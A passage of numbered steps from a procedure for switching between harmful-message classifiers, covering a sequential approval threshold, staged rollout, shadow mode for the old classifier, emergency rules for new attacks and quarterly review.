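6. Approve the switch when the gambler's total reaches 10, which allows a false switch for at most 10% of nominees that don't beat the margin. R would typically replace S in the fourth week. A target of 20 would take about a week longer and let through another 1,750 harmful messages. For a nominee no better than S, the stricter target would save at most 5% of the 4,500-miss switching cost, or 225. Drop a nominee that has not reached 10 after 12 weeks.
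7. Before the full switch, label a sample of the nominee's flags to check its false alarm rate. Then let it make decisions for 5% of users for two weeks, to find technical faults and unexpected kinds of error.
8. After the switch, keep the old classifier in shadow mode so that it can return quickly. Wait four weeks before nominating another challenger, unless there is an emergency.
9. Treat it as an emergency if the incumbent misses more than 25 of a week's 100 independent harmful messages. With a true miss rate of 15%, this would happen by chance in well under 1% of weeks. Flag whatever either the incumbent or the best challenger on the new attack flags, and accept the extra false alarms until the test in step 5 is complete.
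10. Every three months, replay the stored scores and compare this procedure with never switching, always following the latest leader, and fixed share. Add any attack that caused an emergency to the fixed test set.
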